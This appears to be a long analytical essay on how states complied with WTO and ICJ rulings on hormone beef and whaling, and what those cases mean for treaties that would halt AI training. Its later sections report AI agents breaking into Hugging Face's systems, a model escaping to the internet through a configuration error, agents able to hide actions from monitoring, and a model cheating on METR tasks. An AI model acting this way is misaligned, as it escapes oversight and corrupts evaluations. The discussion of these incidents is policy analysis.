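A panel's questions can matter as much as its choice of experts. If it asks whether a pesticide is dangerous, an expert will give his own opinion. If it asks whether a state's studies support that state's conclusion, he has to examine those studies, and even an expert who holds the majority scientific view may well admit that they do. The Appellate Body's 2008 standard of review calls for the second kind of question, so the outcome depends less on who selected the expert. The parties can help by commenting on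 the draft questions and by questioning the experts on their answers.

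## Delay, compliance and withdrawal after the rulings

A tribunal that finds a state's science inadequate depends on that state to act on the finding. The EC lost the hormones case in 1998 and kept its ban. Japan obeyed the 2014 whaling judgment but began a smaller research hunt within two years and later left the convention.

### Thirteen years from complaint to settlement

The WTO cannot repeal a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* (2012) explains that a ruling against the United States does not change federal law until Congress or the executive acts, and much the same was true of the EC. A WTO ruling recommends that the losing state bring its measure into line with the treaty, within a reasonable period if it cannot do so at once. If the state does not comply in time, the complainant can ask for permission to retaliate, usually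 by raising tariffs on the losing state's goods.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | The United States opens its complaint |
| 13 February 1998 | WTO members adopt the ruling against the ban |
| 13 May 1999 | The EC's deadline for complying passes |
| 26 July 1999 | The WTO authorises the United States and Canada to retaliate |
| 22 September 2003 | The EC adopts its new hormones directive |
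| 8 November 2004 | The EC opens a case against the continuing sanctions |
| 16 October 2008 | The Appellate Body rules, and both the ban and the sanctions stay in place |
| 13 May 2009 | The EC and the United States sign a settlement |

An arbitrator set the 1999 deadline, giving the EC 15 months to comply instead of the 39 it had requested so that it could do more research first. He reasoned that the compliance period does not include time for studies meant to justify a measure the WTO has already found unlawful. The EC went ahead with its studies anyway and, according to the Congressional Research Service, decided not to consider lifting the ban until it had reviewed the risks further.

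The United States wanted to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year. Arbitrators cut this to $116.8 million, which *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, describes as an estimate of the yearly harm to American exports. Canada's figure was C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. The United States put 100% duties on Roquefort cheese, truffles, mustard and other European foods. It exempted British goods because the United Kingdom supported lifting the ban.

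Sanctions of this kind do not compensate the injured industry. They made Roquefort more expensive for American shoppers, and ranchers in Texas earned nothing from the increase.

The EC's 2004 case against the sanctions did not settle whether its revised ban was lawful. The Appellate Body upheld a finding that the EC had not proved a breach by the United States, because nobody had established that the EC had removed the measure condemned in 1998 (InforMEA, *United States — Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, 2008). The Appellate Body recommended another proceeding on whether the EC now complied, and the EC took the first step towards one in December 2008. A month later the United States announced a new list of sanctions that would have raised the duty on Roquefort to 300%, and the two sides then negotiated.

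### Why the ban stayed, and what the exporters got instead

The Congressional Research Service gives several reasons for Europe's persistence. In the 1970s, French veal farmers illegally used a synthetic hormone, DES, which consumers linked to reports of hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. Mad cow disease, although unrelated to hormones, made Europeans trust beef less in the 1990s. Many European farmers also welcomed protection from cheaper imports.

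The sanctions were too small to outweigh this. The $116.8 million a year came to about 30 cents for each of some 370 million people. American duties on a similar scale, covering $93 million of imports a year, had failed to end the ban between 1989 and 1996.

The European Food Safety Authority gave the government no reason to change course either. In 2007 it reviewed the newer evidence and concluded that it did not justify revising the earlier assessments. It said that nobody yet knew whether hormone residues contribute to the cancers associated with eating red meat.

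Under the 2009 settlement, the EC admitted 20,000 tonnes a year of duty-free beef from cattle raised without growth hormones, and later increased this quota to 45,000 tonnes. The United States dropped its plan for the new list and removed its remaining duties in May 2011. Canada made a similar deal that year.

The quota was also open to other countries, and Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled most of it. In December 2016, at the request of its beef industry, the United States took steps to restore the duties. The Council of the European Union says the United States asked for a share of the quota in the talks that followed. It got one in August 2019, starting at 18,500 tonnes a year and rising to 35,000 over seven years. USTR's *United States and European Union Sign Breakthrough Agreement on U.S. Beef Access* (2019) values the full amount at about $420 million a year. In December 2019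 the United States decided not to restore the duties, according to USTR's *Section 301- EU Beef*.

If USTR's projection is right, American exporters gained a market worth more than three times the yearly loss the arbitrators estimated in 1999, without adjusting for inflation. But only ranchers who give up hormones can sell into it, and about 90% of cattle on American feedlots receive them. The EU never had to accept the meat it had banned. In May 2026, Spanish cattle farmers were still complaining that European audits had found weak controls in Brazil on oestradiol, one of the substances the EU bans.

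### Japan complies, then leaves

The International Court of Justice took three years and ten months to decide Australia's case against Japan, from the application on 31 May 2010 to the judgment on 31 March 2014. Japan's fleet made four Antarctic voyages in that time. Australia had not asked for an interim order to preserve the parties' positions until the court ruled, so the pending case did not oblige Japan to stop.

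Japan said it was disappointed but would comply. It ended JARPA II, and in the 2014–15 season its ships went to the Antarctic but killed no whales. The judgment did not cover Japan's separate research programme in the North Pacific, which continued with a reduced catch.

The Court had not forbidden research whaling in general, but it said it expected Japan to take account of its reasoning before issuing new permits. Japan's scientists drafted a new Antarctic programme, NEWREP-A, that responded to much of that reasoning. The programme dropped fin and humpback whales and set a target of 333 minkes a year, which the plan derived from the sample size needed to detect changes in the age at which the whales mature. It was set to end after 12 years, with a review halfway through, and included trials of non-lethal methods.

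In February 2015 an expert panel convened by the International Whaling Commission reviewed the proposal and concluded that it did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. Japan supplied further analyses, but these did not satisfy its scientific critics, and the fleet sailed in December 2015.

The new target of 333 minke whales a year was 61% below the old target of 850, but only about a quarter below JARPA II's actual average catch of about 450. Japan took exactly 333 in each of the next four seasons, so the catch matched the target, as it had not under JARPA II.

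No court reviewed NEWREP-A. On 6 October 2015, two months before the fleet left, Japan replaced the declaration under which Australia had sued it. The new one excludes disputes about research on living resources of the sea, and about their conservation, management or exploitation. Japan was entitled to narrow its consent to future cases. It had less reason to do so if it believed its new programme would pass the Court's test, although it may still have wanted to avoid another four years of litigation.

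In September 2018 the Whaling Commission rejected, by 41 votes to 27, a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced in December that it would leave the convention, and did so on 30 June 2019. The next day its whalers began hunting commercially in Japanese waters, with a quota of 227 whales for the rest of the year. In 2024 Japan put a new factory ship into service and added fin whales to the hunt, with a quota of 59.

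After leaving the convention, Japan was no longer bound by the moratorium, but it also lost the exemption for research whaling, and it stopped whaling in the Antarctic. Australia thus got what it had sued for five years after it won the case, mostly because the vote on commercial whaling had led Japan to leave. The judgment may have helped by making research whaling harder to defend, but Japan had threatened to leave long before the ruling.

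### Better science for the same policy

Tribunals can order different remedies when they find the science inadequate. The ICJ ordered Japan to revoke its whaling permits. After a WTO ruling, the losing state can normally choose how to comply, by withdrawing the measure, narrowing it, or supporting it with a proper assessment.

The last option troubles critics because a government can lose, commission research, and announce that the research supports its original policy. The EC's conduct raises this suspicion because its scientific committee published its first opinion against the hormones on 30 April 1999, thirteen days before the deadline and about three years before it had the results of all 17 new studies. Japan interrupted its Antarctic hunt for only one season. Both governments seem to have settled the policy first and then looked for science to support it.

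Yet the treaties allow this response. In 1998 the Appellate Body faulted the EC's evidence but did not hold that hormone-treated beef was safe. The EC was entitled to keep its ban if it could produce a proper assessment that supported it. Under an objective test, it does not matter what the officials who funded the research hoped to find.

Reviewing the evidence again can also lead a government to change its policy, as Australia did after the salmon case. After it lost the apple case, Australia did another review and in 2011 allowed imports of New Zealand apples under less strict rules.

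A state can legitimately answer a ruling with better science, but only if somebody can check that it is better. Both of the longer disputes went wrong here, because the Appellate Body could not finish its review of the EC's new assessment and Japan removed its new programme from the ICJ's reach. A quick second review, limited to whether the state had fixed the flaws in its first attempt, would have served the complainants better than another decade of sanctions or Japan's withdrawal from the treaty.

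### The empty Appellate Body

At the WTO, a second review is now harder to get, and a losing state can stop even the first ruling from taking effect. WTO members appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, so a single government can block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016. The Trump administration blocked every appointment as terms expired, and since 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body has lacked the three judges it needs to hear a case. The Biden administration continued to block appointments, and all seven seats are now vacant.

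According to Murrill, the United States complains that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, let former members finish cases after their terms ended, treated its own earlier rulings as binding precedent, and reviewed facts that were for the panels to decide. Its main complaint is that the Appellate Body created obligations that governments had never accepted, especially on subsidies and on duties against unfairly cheap imports.

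Part of this quarrel is about the standard of review. In 2002 Congress told American negotiators to seek to have panels and the Appellate Body defer more to the "fact-finding and technical expertise" of US agencies that investigate foreign trade practices. Defenders of the Appellate Body reply that it had few resources and that the treaties are often vague. The complaint about deadlines is easy to verify, but the charge of inventing obligations is harder to judge, because a ruling adds an obligation only if the losing side read the treaty correctly.

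A state that loses before a panel can still appeal, even though the WTO's Appellate Body has no members to hear the case. Diplomats call this an "appeal into the void". WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending, unless the parties agree to treat the report as final. Without adoption, the WTO cannot supervise compliance or authorise retaliation. 도, in *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어[디브리핑]*, a Korean newspaper article, describes a September 2020 panel ruling against American tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States appealed and kept the tariffs, which stayed in place under the next president.

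If the EC could have blocked the ruling in 1997, the United States and Canada would have had no authorised sanctions and much less to bargain with. But the EC would also have lost the Appellate Body's review, which corrected several of the panel's errors about risk assessment and, in 2008, objected to the choice of experts. Today a state that thinks a panel has misused its experts can either accept the ruling or block it.

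Some governments have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that it had 61 members in March 2026 and had resolved two appeals. The EU, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan belong to it, but the United States does not. A new salmon dispute between Canada and Australia could therefore still go through a full appeal, while a new hormones dispute between the United States and the EU could not.

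Many losing governments choose not to appeal. Costa Rica let WTO members adopt the 2022 report against its avocado restrictions. By September 2026 there had been 25 appeals into the void, four of them in the previous year, according to the head of the WTO's legal affairs division in the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

Reform of WTO dispute settlement has stalled. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found no reported movement on it since December 2024, and ministers who met in Yaoundé in March 2026 achieved nothing meaningful on WTO reform. A WTO General Council meeting in October also ended without decisions (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). On 24 November, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute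 panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*). The United States refused again, citing 56 examples of what it considers overreach by the Appellate Body. Members had begun to discuss making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void by abolishing all appeals.

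## Clauses for ending a moratorium: whaling and draft AI agreements

Japan left the whaling convention after trying for decades to get the moratorium lifted. The governments that adopted the moratorium in 1982 had promised to review it, and their scientists later devised a method for setting safe catches, but the moratorium stayed in place. A treaty that halts AI training would also need a clause on how the halt ends, and two researchers' proposals for such a treaty handle this differently. OpenAI has paused and restarted its own training without a treaty.

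### The review clause in paragraph 10(e)

Paragraph 10(e) of the convention's Schedule, which sets the zero catch limits, also requires the Whaling Commission to keep the ban under review, "based upon the best scientific advice" (quoted in California Coastal Commission, 2010). By 1990 at the latest, the Whaling Commission had to assess how the ban had affected whale numbers and consider whether to change the paragraph and set different limits.

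This obliges the Commission to consider other limits, but not to adopt any. The paragraph sets no whale population at which hunting can resume. It has no expiry date, so the zero limits continue until the Commission amends the Schedule, which takes three-fourths of the votes cast. The ban itself needed 24 votes under this rule and received 25, with 7 against and 5 abstentions. If 32 governments vote on lifting the ban, nine can keep it in place.

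The International Whaling Commission explained in its *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) that governments had mixed reasons for the moratorium. They could not agree on catch limits, because scientists lacked the information that the existing method required, and they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable. The Commission said the moratorium's wording implied that better science might allow catches of some stocks. Morishita and Goodman (2011) likewise argue in *The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment* that governments did not intend a permanent prohibition. Morishita has represented Japan at the Commission, but the text of the moratorium supports him on this point. This reading does not help a whaling state much, because the moratorium can still last as long as enough governments want it to.

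### A method for setting safe catches

After the vote, the Scientific Committee began a major review of whale stocks. It also spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates catch limits from records of past catches and estimates of current whale numbers. The previous method required information about whales that nobody could reliably obtain. The Committee tested the new procedure on simulated whale populations.

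The Independent's June 1993 report *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* describes two safeguards. Whalers could take nothing from a population that had fallen below 54% of its pre-hunting size, and quotas for other populations had to let them grow to more than 70% of that size. For a stock that had 100,000 whales before hunting began, the quota would be zero if 50,000 remained. If 60,000 remained, whalers could take some, but few enough for the stock to grow past 70,000.

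The Committee, which often disagreed about research whaling, backed the procedure unanimously, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its May 1993 meeting in Kyoto. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the Committee, resigned the post in protest. He told a newspaper that the reasons were political and had nothing to do with science. In his resignation letter he asked what the Committee was for if governments treated its unanimous advice "with contempt". He also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium, because the Commission still had to discuss humane killing and international observers.

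In a letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader replied by asking whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission. This missed his point, since he had asked governments to accept a calculation, not to allow a hunt. The reader's better objection was that nobody outside the Committee had yet established that whaling could be sustainable, as its simulations indicated. Scientists who spend eight years building a model together may overlook the same errors, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than agreement among people who tested it separately. The Commission could have asked outsiders to check the work.

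### Twelve years on inspection

The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994. Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994), an article in a campaigning newspaper, predicted that the moratorium might end within a year. But the Commission had agreed that it first needed an inspection and observation scheme to ensure whalers kept to their limits. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1998* (1998), the zero limits had not changed.

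The demand for inspection was reasonable, because a catch limit protects few whales if nobody checks the catch. But it also gave governments much more to disagree about. In 2001 they were still discussing how many ships should carry observers, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA record of every whale killed, and who should pay.

The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* recounts how the talks ended. In 2004 the Commission's chair proposed a package that would have cancelled paragraph 10(e) on a fixed date. For an initial period, perhaps five years, governments could have allowed commercial whaling only in their own waters. The scientists had advice ready for very few stocks, so most limits would have stayed at zero. Some governments objected to any link between finishing the inspection scheme and lifting the ban. In 2005 Japan proposed its own version, which needed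 39 votes and got 23, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. The following year a working group reported an impasse, and the Commission planned no further formal work.

In 2018 a majority of the Commission endorsed the recovery of whale populations to their levels before industrial whaling. The Committee's procedure aimed for over 70% of the original level, so a stock could meet that target and still fall well short of the level the majority endorsed.

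Hammond's complaint is fair about the 1993 vote, but it is harder to say that governments ignored science in the years that followed. The Committee had worked out how many whales people could safely kill. It had not tried to decide whether they should kill any, and many governments thought they should not. Paragraph 10(e) did not separate the two questions, so whaling states could say that they had met the condition for resuming, while their opponents could say that the Commission had never promised to resume.

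No court reviewed the Commission's refusal, and a whaling state would have had a weak case. The Commission had to review the ban and consider other limits, and it did both repeatedly. Article V of the convention requires amendments to be based on scientific findings, but keeping the ban required no amendment.

### A draft treaty to halt AI training

The most detailed plan for an AI halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty is meant to prevent the creation of AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will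 for it.

The draft limits the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps on a computer chip) used to train a model. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. The ban would cover the kinds of models that companies already make. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

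The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Running constantly at full speed, 16 such chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body would monitor training and propose changes to the limits, but either Council member could veto its decisions.

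The draft's article on training covers restarting individual runs. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour in a model, the technical body can order a pause "until it deems it safe" to continue. A government that discovers a run above the limits must stop it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. The article does not list the evidence the technical body needs in either case.

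For ending the halt as a whole, the commentary suggests four possible conditions:

- a strong research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution

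World leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. The draft's articles on revision and duration include none of these. The treaty would last indefinitely, and the Council could amend it by consensus. If every condition were met but one Council member objected, the halt would continue, much as the whaling ban did. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the treaty harder to weaken under short-term pressure.

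### How much consensus is enough

The draft's consensus requirement resembles one in a public statement from October 2025. Its signers, who number in the tens of thousands, want a ban on developing superintelligence to last until the public strongly supports going ahead and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control.

Neither document explains how to measure a consensus. If 80% of alignment researchers thought a method worked and 20% thought it would fail disastrously, some governments would call that broad agreement, while others would say the minority was far too large when the possible harm is human extinction. The result also depends on whether the count includes researchers whose employers would profit from a restart.

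The statement is clearer than paragraph 10(e) in one respect, because it openly requires public support as well as scientific agreement. In 1993 the scientific committee was unanimous, but the whaling states had too little political support. Under a clause like the statement's, their opponents could have said directly that public support was missing, instead of arguing about the science and then about inspection.

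### Disputes under the draft

Under Article XI of the draft, a state worried about how another state is applying the treaty notifies that state, the Council and the head of the technical body. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council may ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which may include cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities.

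Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping states would wait for a ruling before taking such actions. But the article sets no deadline for the ruling itself. It also sets no standard of review, leaving unclear whether the Council should reassess the technical body's science or only check that the body had good grounds.

Suppose the technical body lets an American company resume a paused run, and Brazil thinks the evidence is too weak. Brazil can demand an explanation from the United States within five days and then go to the Council. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States, as a member, can block a ruling against itself. If China has the same doubts, it can veto the technical body's approval without using Article XI, and the draft does not require it to give a reason. Only the United States and China, the two most powerful members, can therefore stop a restart, regardless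 of how strong the scientific case against it is.

The researchers based Article XI on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but they left that option out. Adding it would let Brazil take its dispute to the Court, though the Court might not rule quickly enough, since it took almost four years to decide the whaling case.

### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

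*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses on how such a treaty should end. Finke assumes a training limit similar to the one in Scher and colleagues' draft and expects governments to raise it in steps. They may raise the limit when a relaxation condition is met, and the treaty ends when a termination condition is met.

Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none specified when its purpose would be achieved and it could end. The treaties mainly covered what happens if a state wants to leave early. Finke does not discuss the whaling moratorium, which comes closer to specifying an end because it at least called for a science-based review by a set date.

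Finke rates seven approaches against four criteria. An accurate condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try hard to satisfy it on paper. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. The other two criteria are whether a condition leaves states enough control over their own affairs and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

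| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
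| Conditions that states specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one author's judgements, and some are debatable. Finke gives a record without incidents a high rating for verifiability, but says it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused a particular harm. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents on purpose. A clean record would also be weak evidence about more powerful models that nobody has trained yet, so a medium rating for accuracy seems generous.

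Progress in preparedness means better safety research and a society more able to cope with advanced AI. Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion and rates only this approach high on it. The difficulty is deciding when there has been enough progress.

### The expert council

One solution is to relax the limit once a council of AI safety experts approves. Governments could ask the council to estimate the risk of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the treaty. The treaty should be able to end when it no longer reduces that risk by much. Finke's example mistakenly reverses this condition, ending the treaty if the risk is substantially lower with the treaty in place.

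Finke thinks states might reject the council's verdict. A government may worry most about unemployment while the council worries most about AI systems escaping human control, or it may be more or less cautious than the experts. If the council's approval were binding, governments might feel they were giving up too much control and refuse to join. Food-safety law handles a similar problem by letting each state decide how much risk it accepts. That works less well for AI, because one country's decision to train a dangerous model could harm every other country.

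The council could instead judge narrower technical questions that governments chose in advance. It might ask whether researchers can prove that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs, or explain those outputs fully from the system's internal workings. This leaves more of the policy choice to governments, but a narrow test can be misleading. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A council relying on the first result would have approved a system with a serious weakness.

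### What happens if governments cannot agree

Finke recommends a treaty that lasts five years. A new organisation set up at the start would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the moratorium, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The governments would have to accept these conditions, because Finke thinks the organisation might be too strict or too lax if it decided alone. If the governments could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

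Under Scher and colleagues' AI plan, a deadlock would keep the halt in place, because it continues until the Council agrees to lift it. The whaling ban works the same way, continuing until three-fourths of the votes go against it. Under Finke's plan, a deadlock would end the halt, because it expires unless governments agree to extend it. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a single government that wants to resume training can block it. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead let a chosen group of members decide, which would reduce this danger.

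The rules on withdrawal also differ. Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is shorter than in most treaties. The fastest builders have taken about that long to complete a large AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if there were no such rival. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. That state would therefore leave without the clusters it needs for large-scale training, whereas Japan could send out its whaling ships the day after it left the whaling convention.

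Continuing the halt by default is safer when the danger may be irreversible. But as the whaling moratorium shows, a state that sees no realistic way to end a ban has less reason to join the agreement or stay in it. One compromise would keep the halt by default but let a smaller majority lift it once an expert body finds that specified conditions have been met. Governments could still refuse to lift the halt, but a few of them could no longer block the decision indefinitely.

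### OpenAI's restarts in 2026

No treaty governed the training pauses of 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed these tasks one by one to decide which could safely resume.

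On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety rules. It also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, according to its *Path to Astra*, published in September. OpenAI thus resolved the doubt in favour of caution, as a regulator might by putting the burden of proof on the developer.

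OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) quotes the company's condition for going ahead, which was to "establish more evidence of alignment" through smaller runs and tests. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. An outsider could not have predicted that date from the condition, which did not specify how much more evidence was needed.

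OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce the resumption until 23 October.

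The day before that announcement, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

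OpenAI knew its own systems better than any outsider did, and it accepted costly delays that no treaty required. It also had a commercial interest in restarting, much as Japan had an interest in the whaling permits it issued to its own researchers. OpenAI seriously tested its defences by trying to break them, which was more than a promise to be careful. But training had been running for 22 days when the public learned of the October restart, so the announcement came too late for anyone outside the company to object beforehand.

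## Reviewing an expert finding that AI training may resume

OpenAI decided alone when its training could restart. Under a treaty, an expert council might decide instead, and a state that disagreed might ask a tribunal to review the finding. No such case is known, so this section analyzes a hypothetical one. The treaty, the council and its test results are invented, but the legal tests come from the food-safety, fisheries and whaling cases.

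### Seven votes to four

A treaty bans training AI models above a fixed amount of computing power. The limit rises tenfold once a council of eleven experts finds that methods for alignment and interpretability are adequate. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. The council has published two criteria:

- Auditors must find at least 95% of the hidden goals that researchers deliberately plant in test models. The test models must be comparable to those that developers will train after the restart.
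- The models that developers start from must have a time horizon below 100 hours, because nobody has tested the monitoring methods on more capable ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time.

Researchers plant one hidden goal in each of 200 test models at three levels of computing power, and the auditors look for them:

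| Computing power used in training | Hidden goals found |
|---|---|
| One hundredth of the current limit | 198 of 200 (99%) |
| One tenth of the limit | 196 of 200 (98%) |
| At the limit | 192 of 200 (96%) |
| Ten times the limit | No tests |

Seven experts vote that the methods are adequate. They write in their report that the results will carry over to larger models, but do not explain why. The other four point out that the success rate fell by one percentage point and then by two. They expect it to fall by four next, to 92%. The seven could reply that a difference of four models in 200 may be due to chance, but they do not discuss this in their report.

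Kenya asks the treaty's dispute body to overturn the finding. The governments that want to resume training defend it.

### How the finding fares under each test

Kenya would probably lose under the rational-relationship test from *EC–Hormones*, which requires only that the science reasonably support the decision. The seven experts are well qualified, and the auditors found 96% of the hidden goals in the largest models tested. Kenya could argue that these tests were not specific enough because they did not cover the larger models that developers will train. The EC lost in 1998 for a similar reason, because its studies did not deal with hormone residues in meat. But the council's evidence is much more relevant than the EC's was, since it covers the same tools at three levels of computing power.

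The four steps from the 2008 hormones ruling help Kenya more. The council's sources are respectable and its methods are sound, but a tribunal must also check whether the evidence supports each conclusion. The council concluded that auditors will still find 95% of hidden goals in models trained with ten times the computing power, but it gave no reason for believing this. Kenya should therefore win without having to prove that the true figure is lower. The council could repair the finding by supplying a reason, for example by showing that the auditors missed some goals because of a software fault that they have since fixed.

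Under the objective reasonableness test from the whaling case, the tribunal would compare the finding with the council's own criteria. The council required test models comparable to the future ones, but it had none. A better explanation might not fix this, and the council might have to run new tests or change the criterion.

This result depends on how carefully the council wrote its criteria. If it had required only a 95% success rate in tests, the finding would have met that criterion, even though the evidence would have been no better. A council that expects a challenge therefore has a reason to write easy criteria. Governments can prevent this by writing the criteria themselves, or by letting the tribunal ask whether a criterion is a sensible measure of "adequate".

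Under the "best available" standard from the sandeel arbitration, the missing tests might not matter. The treaty bans new models above the limit, so the council could argue that it used the best evidence anyone could reasonably have obtained. Kenya would answer that larger models may already exist. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave models from before the halt in use and allow limited further training on them. Under similar rules, researchers could have planted hidden goals in those older models. If so, better evidence was available, and Kenya should win.

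If no such models existed, the standard would favour a restart for a poor reason. The standard suits ministers who have to manage a fishery this year with whatever advice they can get. The council can wait, so it must also decide whether the best available evidence is good enough.

### Minority science in reverse

The WTO's tests raise another problem if most of the experts oppose resuming training. If only four of the eleven think the methods adequate, and the treaty leaves the final decision to governments, those governments could restart training on the advice of the four. *EC–Hormones* lets a government act on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected sources, and the 2008 steps accept a minority view as a scientific basis. Applied unchanged, both would help governments resume training against the advice of most of the council.

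WTO law lets a state rely on a minority scientific view so that it can protect people from a danger most scientists doubt. If that view is wrong, the state has restricted trade unnecessarily. But a mistaken minority view that AI training can safely resume could harm people in every country, including those whose governments opposed the restart.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, uses the WTO passages as the WTO did, in support of restrictions. It quotes the *EC–Hormones* passage and a similar one from a 2001 WTO ruling on asbestos to argue that governments may restrict AI before scientists agree on the danger. The same reasoning supports keeping a halt in place on the advice of a respectable minority of scientists, but not ending one on such advice.

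Taken literally, however, that rule would let a few dissenters keep the halt in place for ever. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts on AI risks and remedies would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. A better rule would require the council to answer any dissent that rests on specific evidence others can check. Kenya's four experts meet that condition because they pointed to a decline in the test results and said how they expect it to continue. The council would have to explain why it disagrees with them, but it would not have to persuade them. It could give a much shorter answer to an expert who said only that AI is unpredictable.

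### One model, three time horizons

The council's 100-hour criterion looks easier to check than its judgement about hidden goals, but a real measurement shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. In June 2026 METR (2026), one of the groups that later examined OpenAI's security, tried to measure the time horizon of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

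| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. When METR discarded the attempts, it lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

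If developers wanted to build on this model, it would meet the council's criterion under two of the scoring rules and fail it under the third. A tribunal has no good way to decide which figure is right, and METR itself did not claim to know. But the tribunal could review how the council chose among them.

The tribunal could check whether the council fixed the scoring rule before seeing the results. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. If the council had adopted this practice in advance, it could answer the suspicion that it chose the rule to get the result it wanted, as Japan seemed to have chosen research periods that led to a sample of about 850 whales.

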